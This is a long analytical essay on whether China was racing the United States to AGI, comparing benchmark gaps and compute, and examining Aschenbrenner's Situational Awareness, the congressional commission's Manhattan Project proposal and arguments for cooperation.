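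The number is plausible for what it measures. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six calculations per active parameter for each training token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The main training run used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion calculations a second. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed at standard precision, which well-run training often achieves.

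But the $5.576 million covers only rented chip time, so it doesn't include salaries or the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek said the figure also excludes earlier research and trial runs. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series during post-training, the last stage of its training. DeepSeek counted only 5,000 hours of chip time for that stage, so the figure almost certainly leaves out the cost of building the R1 model too.

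The $5.6 million paid for one training run, but some people compared it with an American company's yearly spending. It is fairer to compare training runs. Epoch estimates, in a figure it labels speculative, that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight times as much computing power as training V3. If that is right, DeepSeek was impressively efficient, and some of its advantage came from training its model later, when everyone knew more.

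### Why the measures disagree

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 was more alarming than Epoch's scores. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 per cent in January 2024 but by under 2 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later.

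Some of that narrowing comes from the limits of the tests. V3 scored 88.5 per cent on MMLU, and when the leading models are near the maximum, a better model can't score much higher. Chatbot Arena has a similar problem, because most users ask ordinary questions that several models answer well. Epoch's index includes harder tests, so it can still distinguish models that score about the same on easier ones.

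How many months a follower lags depends on how fast the leader is improving. In July 2024 Chinese models trailed American ones by about 5 points, which amounted to a lag of around 15 months because American models had improved slowly since GPT-4. In December the gap was about 6 points, but DeepSeek's V3 scored just above the three-and-a-half-month-old o1-preview, which put the lag at about that length. DeepSeek's claim to have matched GPT-4o would put it at seven months. By either measure the lag had at least halved, though the gap in scores had hardly changed. The leading American scores had risen about 4 points in the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rose 12 in six months. Chinese developers didn't catch up in that half-year, but they sped up enough to keep the gap about the same.

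Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A project at SPAR (2026), a research mentoring programme, found that the size of the gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the measure. It also found that companies report scores about 5 points higher than independent testers do, with similar margins for American and Chinese companies.

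Comparing computing power leads to yet another conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The specifications of Chinese chips are improving, but Epoch AI described the software needed to use them as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

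More computing power doesn't always produce a much better model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch estimates that training it took over a hundred times as much computing power as training V3, and it scored less than a point higher. But a company with more chips can try more ideas, serve more customers and run more copies of its models. If AI research comes to depend on AI systems, the number of copies could matter a great deal.

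The right measure of the lead over China depends on the risk in question. The time lag matters for someone worried about Chinese cyberattacks next year, because a model seven months behind can still do a lot of damage. Chips matter more if the concern is who will have the strongest AI in 2028. A speaker who says China is close behind and one who says the lead is enormous can therefore both be citing good data.

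Estimates from 2026 don't settle whether Chinese models are catching up. Epoch AI first put the average lag of the best open-weight models, whatever their country, at three months, then at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite trend. According to NDTV, it estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and were now four to seven months behind. The institute's study covers only cyber tasks, so Chinese models could be catching up in hacking while open models in general fall slightly further behind. Neither estimate suggests that the lead of a year or two that Anthropic wanted to lock in existed in 2026.

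### Whether Beijing was racing

China could be a close rival in AI without its government trying to reach AGI first, and Transformer found little sign that it was trying. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI but does not commit the government to any of them. China's main economic planning agency compared AI to steam engines and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe a useful tool as easily as a superhuman one.

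Most of this is hindsight, because neither the State Council's AI+ plan nor the five-year plan was out when Altman and Amodei published. The State Council issued the AI+ plan, which concentrates on spreading applications through industry, in August 2025.

Public plans are also weak evidence of secret intentions. The United States didn't announce the Manhattan Project, and Chinese leaders might not announce a decision to race. Their use of computing power is better evidence, because a crash programme would need enormous numbers of chips in very large data centres, which are hard to hide. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

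The companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's engineers opened their paper on V3 by describing language models as closing the gap to AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). But they had much less money to pursue it. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including its public share sale, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

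The Chinese state was spending heavily on parts of the AI supply chain. In May 2024 it set up a third national fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI industry. A government racing to AGI would want to do both, but so would one that wanted better factories and less dependence on American chips.

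### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race is largely an American invention. In his book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he calls the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

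Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that U.S. companies are racing but rejects the claim that China is. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also accepts, in a passage of the chapter that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might one day let whoever leads keep the lead indefinitely. He thinks the claim about China is dangerous because it misinforms policy and because Beijing may start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

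Rendall and colleagues mostly agree. They see none of the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do. Their support is less independent than it seems, because they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Transformer's article does too, since it came out of a paper he co-wrote.

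The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Beijing's aims may not matter much. If DeepSeek or Alibaba built AGI for its own reasons, the Communist Party could take control of it the next day. The Party's leaders could also change their minds quickly, while chip factories and power stations take years to build. A country that waited for proof that China was racing might therefore start building too late.

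This is a good argument for keeping a lead and watching what China builds, but a weaker one for telling the public that China is racing now, because it holds equally well if China isn't. Acting on the argument could also push China into racing, as Suleyman and Tegmark warned in 2024.

If Beijing changed course, how much time the United States had would depend on how the gap is measured. Chinese companies would start a few months behind in models but much further behind in computing power, and the chip controls are meant to keep them there. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin takes a middle position, accepting that the competition and its risks are real but questioning whether both countries are in a decisive race to AGI.

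### A race without a finish line

Even if both countries were racing to AGI, the winner might not gain a lasting advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge about it leaks so easily. The leader doesn't pull away, they argue, because much of what it learns soon helps its rivals.

They describe several ways that AI advances spread to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1 so good. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Spies can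 also steal technology that companies keep secret.

OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but by releasing the model it showed rivals that the approach worked, so they could start copying it. DeepSeek released the full R1 four months later.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. China still can't match the most advanced chipmaking machines or American stealth aircraft after decades of trying, because much of the skill involved is in factories and experienced workers. By their reasoning, the United States could keep a long lead in chips but probably not in models, so someone who accepts their whole argument can still support export controls.

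The strongest objection to their argument is that AI could start to improve itself. Amadori and colleagues describe, without endorsing, a school of thought which holds that once AI systems can do most AI research, better systems will produce still better ones faster, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up.

A four-month lag, like DeepSeek's with R1, could matter little now but be decisive later if AI progress speeds up. As a made-up example, if AI systems doubled in capability every year, the leader's would be about 26 per cent more capable than those of a rival four months behind. If they doubled every month, the leader's would be 16 times as capable. The history of o1 and R1 therefore doesn't prove that a lead will always be worth little.

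Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that chips, factories and electricity would limit how fast even a self-improving AI could advance, and that the rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also predicts that Chinese companies would follow closely behind any American breakthrough. It argues that unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

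Both sides are guessing about a situation that hasn't happened yet. They disagree mainly about whether self-improvement would be fast enough to outpace leaks, and no evidence available to Altman or Amodei in 2024 settled that. Amodei's company, Anthropic, already believed something similar. In a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported in 2023 and Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction was about competition between companies, and Amodei applied much the same idea to countries in the entente strategy.

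### Whether AGI looked nearer

A country's lead of a few months today may matter a lot if AGI is three years away, but it hardly matters if AGI is 30 years away. An executive who came to expect AGI sooner could therefore become more worried about China without learning anything new about the country.

The best public evidence of 2024 came from reasoning models. Before o1, developers had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data. OpenAI showed that a model also does better when it uses more computing power on each answer, which gave the industry a second way to make progress. On Epoch's index, o1-preview scored 5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was less than three months old. The full o1 added 7 more points in December, and OpenAI announced its successor, o3, later that month.

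Altman published his article seven weeks before o1-preview came out. The model might still have prompted it, because he ran the company that was building the model and had probably seen early results by July. Outsiders can't check what he saw or what he made of it. But his argument didn't depend on AGI being near, so the article would be an odd way to react to a breakthrough of that kind.

Amodei published his essay a month after o1-preview was released, and his argument depends on powerful AI arriving soon. He thought it could come as early as 2026, but he had been giving similar estimates since 2023, so the reasoning models confirmed what he already expected. Other experts had also brought their forecasts forward before 2024. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the estimated date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all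 tasks was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

An executive who came to expect AGI sooner, but changed no other view, would also have had as much reason to call for a slowdown as for a democratic lead. Nearer AGI leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which is why Tegmark and others concluded that nobody should race. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in 2026, when he thought progress had sped up sharply.

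### Whether cooperation looked less likely

In 2023 Altman told a Beijing audience that China should help write the rules for AI. If he or other executives had lost hope of China's cooperation by mid-2024, trying to stay ahead of China could have seemed the best option left.

The company leaders had some reason to be discouraged. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI risks. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced no significant results, though the two sides identified risks that needed more work. On 17 July, eight days before Altman's article, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

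There were also encouraging signs. Wasil and Durgin collected statements from Chinese scientists and officials who worried about the same extreme risks as their American counterparts. They looked only for people who took those risks seriously, so they can't show how common such views were. A Chinese standards committee had told AI providers to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 29 governments acknowledged the dangers of the most advanced AI, and had said it would support discussion of an international body under the United Nations. But China stayed outside the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States and Britain were setting up.

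In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this point took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and Beijing didn't want to be seen to disagree with Moscow. He considers the agreement significant, though he worked on it himself. A pessimist would reply that if it takes a year to agree on something that almost nobody opposes, a treaty limiting the best AI systems might take decades.

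That was a good reason to doubt that diplomacy could keep up with AI, but it came too late to explain Altman's or Amodei's statements. The two governments had not yet met when Altman spoke to the Beijing conference, but by July 2024 they had met once. Sullivan's main reasons for thinking AI harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, such as the difficulty of counting algorithms and the number of private companies involved, were just as strong in 2023.

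Neither Altman nor Amodei gave failed talks as a reason for his position. Altman still wrote in July that the United States would have to engage with China, and he continued to propose an international body. Amodei wanted democracies to gain a large lead and then offer rivals a deal. He may never have had much hope of a deal on equal terms, in which case the events of 2024 didn't cause his doubts.

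### Which statements came first

Zuckerberg's letter and Altman's article, published two days later, came before nearly all the strong evidence. By then Chinese companies had caught up with a 15-month-old American model, and the one official meeting on AI had achieved little. That was enough to justify a warning that the American lead might shrink, but not to show that China was about to overtake the United States or was trying to reach AGI first. Altman didn't base his argument on this evidence.

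Amodei's essay came after o1-preview and Qwen2.5 but before the R1 preview, V3 and the Biden–Xi statement. On timing alone, he had a better case than Altman for changing his mind about strategy toward China. But he had less to change his mind about, because he had already asked for limits on China's access to chips in 2023.

The strongest evidence that China was close arrived between 20 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released the full R1. Wang's advertisement appeared the next day. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, Google's statement that democracies should lead and OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration all followed within two months. The people behind them could point to a Chinese company that had matched the previous year's best American models and copied a new technique in a few months. The public evidence about Beijing's intentions, by contrast, was thin when a congressional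 commission claimed in November 2024 that China was racing to AGI, and it remained thin in 2026.

DeepSeek's success helps explain why race rhetoric became so common in early 2025, but not why Altman and Amodei took it up the year before. If they changed their minds in 2024, it was probably because of an argument or something they had seen in private. The public evidence supported concern about China, but it had not changed suddenly enough to force a new conclusion.

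## Essays calling for a national AGI project, and their influence

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is the obvious candidate if any argument changed executives' minds in 2024. The 165-page series of essays came out in June, the month before Altman's article. Aschenbrenner predicted that AGI would arrive around 2027, that whoever led in developing it would gain overwhelming military power, and that the US government would take charge of the work by 2028.

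### From trend lines to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts with an estimate, in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, that the computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He also estimated that better algorithms were cutting the amount a model needed at about the same rate. Together, the two trends make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year.

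Four years at that rate would give 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was 100,000 times, which would also require companies to build a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, as he thought plausible. His full range ran from 1,000 to a million times. Effective compute had grown about 100,000 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he compared the improvement to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He argued that another increase of that size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job, which is what he meant by AGI.

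He also counted on what he called unhobbling, or changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He suggested that a little extra training might teach models to plan, check their own work and think about a problem for much longer. Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which did some of this. His prediction was good, though he had recently worked at OpenAI. He said the essays drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

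Aschenbrenner admitted that his estimates were very uncertain. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, and progress could stall if they found no way around the shortage.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagined what would happen once AI could do AI research. A leading company had a few hundred researchers, but by 2027 the industry's chips might run AIs equivalent to 100 million researchers. He thought they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, for another 100,000-fold gain.

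Aschenbrenner conceded that the main obstacle was a shortage of chips, since all these researchers would need them for experiments and adding researchers would not add chips. He replied that they would make fewer mistakes and choose better experiments, so they could get at least ten times as much out of the same hardware. His argument required only a tenfold speed-up from a roughly millionfold increase in research effort. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner called this perhaps the most compelling form of the counterargument he had heard. If the last part of a researcher's job proved hard to automate, he expected the speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, by the end of the decade.

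### Where China enters the argument

The argument so far does not involve China. To conclude that America must win, Aschenbrenner needed three more claims, which he made mostly in the China chapter of *Situational Awareness*: that a lead in AI brings military dominance, that China could compete, and that no treaty would hold.

Aschenbrenner based the military claim on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth largest in the world and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. He attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argued that if superintelligence fits a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's. He thought the leading country could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

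He considered Chinese models second-rate in mid-2024 but thought China could catch up by building faster or by stealing American secrets. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He estimated that their secret algorithms would be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas the chip controls perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs.

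His conclusion depends more on the risk of theft than on construction. He expected American algorithms to provide a fairly comfortable lead unless they were stolen. His argument therefore supports better security more than greater speed, because any discoveries a company leaks also advance China's research. He was willing to have American companies work 10 per cent more slowly to prevent leaks, and thought security might be the most important thing to fix immediately.

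Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it wasn't yet convinced AGI was coming, and he advised Americans to plan as though it soon would be. Because he did not claim that China was already racing to AGI, evidence that Beijing had other priorities in 2024 doesn't refute him, and his essays can't be used as evidence that China was racing.

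Leopold Aschenbrenner called an international AI safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would have too much to gain by cheating. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so hiding a few more would not have changed much. He argued that an AI agreement would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, under which the first country to cheat gains a huge advantage. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, countries would be strongly tempted to run secret projects.

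The full argument holds only if AGI comes soon, AI improves itself quickly, a lead brings military dominance, China can compete, and agreements fail. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about a third. That is plenty of reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify Aschenbrenner's certainty that the United States must win.

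### A government project by 2028

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take control of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without nationalisation, and that the companies might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

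He normally distrusted government involvement in technology, but said that working at an AI company had changed his mind. He argued that private companies could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that competition would stop them from slowing down when safety required it. He also thought no chief executive should command such a powerful technology, and asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal.

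Aschenbrenner said he was mainly predicting that a national AGI project would happen, whether or not it was good. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, replies that presenting AGI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Any public warning may change what people do, so this objection doesn't show that he was wrong. But he was hardly a neutral forecaster, since he also urged the government to start early. In October 2026, his deadline was more than a year away. The government had not merged the AI companies, though it had begun to intervene in which models they released and to whom.

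### His dismissal and his fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025). He said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, and that this was normal at the company. He believed the real reason was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns.

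Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, around the time he published the essays. It bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and other companies that would gain from spending on AI. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had reported a 47 per cent gain after fees for the first half of that year. An article in Lawfare cited the fund as a reason to examine his claims closely, and expressed doubt that current methods could produce AGI as soon as he said.

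The fund gave him a reason to exaggerate, but it is also some evidence that he believed his forecast, since a spokesperson said he had invested almost all his net worth in it. It is weaker evidence that he believed the part about China, because the fund's shares could rise as companies built data centres, whichever country was ahead. When DeepSeek's R1 frightened investors in January 2025, the fund bought shares while others sold, according to an investor who advises it.

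Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed because they had argued for caution and thought he had turned their arguments into a sales pitch. A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Who read it

The essays spread quickly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, described the series as one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*. On 23 June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised the main predictions for a general audience, including that AGI secrets would leak to China.

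Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, shared the essays in late September, about six weeks before the election. Brakel (2024) mentioned her post that week in *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner. Her post shows that the essays had reached the Trump family, but not that her father read them or that they affected his policies. Some of his allies had drafted an order on military AI by July, before she shared the essays.

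Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed the essays around, but she did not name any of these people. Aaronson told her that he had expected some general or security official to read the essays and decide to act. He also worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use them, regardless of what Aschenbrenner believed.

The evidence that the essays influenced company leaders is indirect. A former OpenAI employee remembered Aschenbrenner previewing some of the themes at a company-wide meeting, so people around Altman, and perhaps Altman himself, could have heard them before the essays came out. By October 2025, Aschenbrenner's fiancée, Avital Balwit, was Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, and his former roommate Sholto Douglas was a researcher there. He thanked both in the essays for "formative discussions". These links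 make it likely that Amodei knew the argument by October 2024, but not that it changed his mind.

Aschenbrenner also drew on ideas from AI company leaders. He quoted Amodei on whether a shortage of training data would stop progress. He opened his first chapter with a remark that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had made around 2015, which Aschenbrenner had got from Amodei, and he also thanked Sutskever. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well.

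This suggests that Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner drew on a common source. If they had spent years among people who expected AGI soon and feared that China might steal it, they could easily have reached similar conclusions without copying one another. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predated the essays, as Altman had reportedly used it in 2017.

### Shared premises and a missing conclusion

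| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Altman, July 2024 | Amodei, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected arrival | AGI around 2027 | No date | Powerful AI possibly by 2026 |
| Staying ahead | Prevent theft; build huge clusters in America | Prevent theft; build data centres and power plants | Build quickly; deny rivals chips |
| Who is in charge | The US government, with companies as partners | Companies, with government help | A coalition of democracies, with no call for a state takeover |
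| Offer to rivals | Shared benefits and no interference, once America's victory is clear | Talks on norms, including with China | Shared benefits, once competing looks hopeless |

Altman and Aschenbrenner made similar proposals. Both wanted better protection for model weights, many more power plants and data centres, and a coalition of democracies. Altman put security first, a few weeks after Aschenbrenner, whom he had fired, publicly called the industry's security dreadful. He may have been answering that criticism, but he had already told the Senate in 2023 how OpenAI guarded its weights. His other proposals were for things OpenAI needed anyway.

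Altman did not predict an intelligence explosion or give a date for AGI, the two claims that make Aschenbrenner's argument urgent. He also thought norms should involve engaging with China, whereas Aschenbrenner expected no useful treaty until America had almost won.

Aschenbrenner's plan is much closer to the entente strategy in Amodei's essay. In both, democracies gain a lead, share AI's benefits with countries that cooperate, and then offer a deal to rivals who can see they are losing. Both men also cited Atoms for Peace, but this is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other, because other policy writers were using the same model that summer and everyone involved had been reading about nuclear weapons.

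Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differed about the terms to offer rivals. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in their affairs in return for limits on dangerous AI. Amodei hoped to change how authoritarian governments treated their own people, and perhaps to weaken those governments. Beijing would probably find Aschenbrenner's offer easier to accept, though he wrote more harshly about China's rulers than Amodei did. Aschenbrenner also thought China's domestic chips might be good enough and that protecting secrets mattered more, while Amodei relied mainly on denying China hardware.

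Neither Altman nor Amodei wanted the government to take over. In a podcast interview that accompanied the essays, Aschenbrenner said the question was "whether liberal democracy survives" (quoted in Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Altman and Amodei also presented the contest in those terms, but if democracy is at stake, it is strange to leave the work to competing private companies. Aschenbrenner addressed that problem by calling for a national project. The two chief executives kept the premises that supported their companies but did not adopt the conclusion that would have taken control away from them. They may have had good reasons, such as doubts about how well a government would run the project, but they can't simply have been converted by the essays.

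### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual list of recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to start asking about such a project in 2026 or 2027.

The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to Transformer, it also wanted the defence secretary to give a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, to items the project needed, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Aschenbrenner's plan also allowed for defence contracts, but it put the government in command, which the commission's recommendation did not clearly do.

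The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the project. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report contained no evidence for this. Lovely asked why, if Helberg had good evidence, the commission had left it out, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

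Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI both as at least as good as people and as better than the sharpest minds at every task, so nobody could be sure when the project had succeeded. The definition matters more than the wrong names because Congress would be funding the project to build AGI.

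He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning that people can fear a rival more than the evidence justifies, but it isn't evidence about what China is doing.

The policy analyst Dean Ball also noticed that the commission never justified its most radical proposal. According to Transformer, he thought the Manhattan Project idea read more like a throwaway line to attract attention than a serious plan. That is plausible for the name, which newspapers were bound to repeat, but less convincing for the contracting powers and the priority rating, which are specific and would be worth a lot to the industry even if nobody ever built AGI.

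The commission could have got the idea for its recommendation through Helberg, without anyone there reading Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Transformer described Helberg as a very close friend of Altman's and said the language reflected OpenAI's own story about AI. He was also seeking influence in Trump's circle. These connections don't show who suggested the wording.

The essays had successors, including *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argued that a national project would need secure data centres from the beginning because nobody could add proper security at the last minute. It warned that without them, the United States could enter the late stages of a race with hardware that China had already compromised. Aschenbrenner had made much the same case about security a year earlier.

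### What winning would mean

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, responded to Lovely's article with a long comment, which Lovely then published. Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been talking to Chinese investors, researchers and officials. Hsu had found no interest among them in an AI arms race. They expected to let the Americans go first, then copy what worked and make money from it. This account is second-hand and covers only the people Hsu met, but it contradicted what he had predicted for years, which makes it somewhat more credible.

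Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won. If it built AGI a year before China could, China would see that AGI was possible and rush to build its own. During that year, the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten to bomb them, sell China the technology or enjoy the economic growth. Gwern thought that people who called for a race had not chosen among these options and would never carry out some of them.

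Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once it could no longer win the race. This would require a lead so large that China would have no hope if it refused, so the answer to Gwern's question depends on whether superintelligence would really bring military dominance.

A lead in superintelligence might not be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas China could do terrible damage if only a few of its own survived a first strike. The coalition also won with equipment it had spent years building and learning to use. A superintelligent system could design a better missile defence in a week, but somebody would still have to make and test thousands of interceptors. Aschenbrenner himself thought China was better at building things, so a contest that depended on factories might reduce the American advantage.

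He could reply that the first decisive weapon might be software. A system that could break into military networks would need no new factory, and he thought automated factories would soon make the other weapons. His argument also required only a large advantage, not unlimited power. Cyberattacks are the more believable part of this argument. It is much less clear how anyone could become confident within months that they had found every nuclear submarine, and a president who was 95 per cent sure would still be risking several cities.

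### Brakel's case for cooperation

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that even people who believe in military dominance should not want a race. If China and Russia thought the United States was about to become permanently dominant, they would probably attack before that happened, so racing would increase the danger of nuclear war. And if nobody could control the AI, it would destroy the winner along with everyone else.

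Brakel thought China might cooperate. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024 and raised AI risk at a meeting of the party's Central Committee the next month. Brakel admitted that other prominent Chinese figures, including the science minister, opposed restraint. He wanted Western governments to use meetings in November and in Paris in February to strengthen the position of those in China who favoured caution.

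Aschenbrenner had already conceded much of this. He thought that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", that controlling superintelligence was an unsolved problem, and that the world might go to war. He still preferred to race, because he expected any agreement to break down as soon as one side saw a chance to win. He thought a large lead would at least let America pause for safety and might persuade China to accept a settlement.

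Brakel did not explain how either country could check that the other was keeping an agreement, and the Paris meeting went badly when the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. But Aschenbrenner's alternative has a similar gap, because it requires China to notice that it is losing early enough to accept a deal, without becoming frightened enough to attack. The two men's advice is compatible on two measures that governments can take in the meantime: holding expert meetings on keeping AI under human control, which would cost little, and improving security at AI companies.

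### The timing test

*Situational Awareness* came out before Altman's article, Zuckerberg's letter and Amodei's essay, so it could have influenced all three. But it came too late to have given the leaders their basic views, because Altman, Amodei and Wang had all made early versions of their arguments to Congress in 2023.

The essays are a better explanation of why the argument became easier to make in public. Before June 2024, an executive who talked about superintelligence and military dominance risked sounding eccentric. Afterwards, the press and some people close to power had a long, confident version of the argument from a former OpenAI employee. That may have persuaded Altman and Amodei that their audience was ready, though neither gave this as a reason for speaking out.

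The essays may have influenced Amodei's plan more than his wish for a democratic lead, since his offer to rivals closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. But researchers at RAND and elsewhere were working on similar ideas. Altman would probably have written much the same article without the essays, because little in it depends on them. Without them, Amodei might have explained his strategy in less detail, but he would almost certainly still have wanted to keep chips from China.

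## Washington's consensus on China and the companies' political repositioning

The executives who began talking about an AI race in 2024 were addressing politicians who already agreed with much of what they said. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about taxes, immigration and what to do about technology companies, but most members of both parties wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The executives may have learned which arguments worked without changing their own views.

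To get a law through Congress, a company usually needs support from both parties, since most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to go forward. A company that asks for cheap power or lighter rules in its own name gives many members a reason to refuse, because some Democrats will see a favour to a rich company and some Republicans will see more federal spending. Members of both parties can support the same request, and explain their votes at home, if it is presented as a way to stay ahead of China. Lobbyists notice which argument is better received and use it again. This doesn't require lying, because an executive who has several honest reasons for wanting a power station can lead with the one senators like best.

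If this is what happened, the consensus should have come before the rhetoric, and companies should have kept the arguments that both parties liked and dropped those that appealed to only one.

### Agreement about the rival

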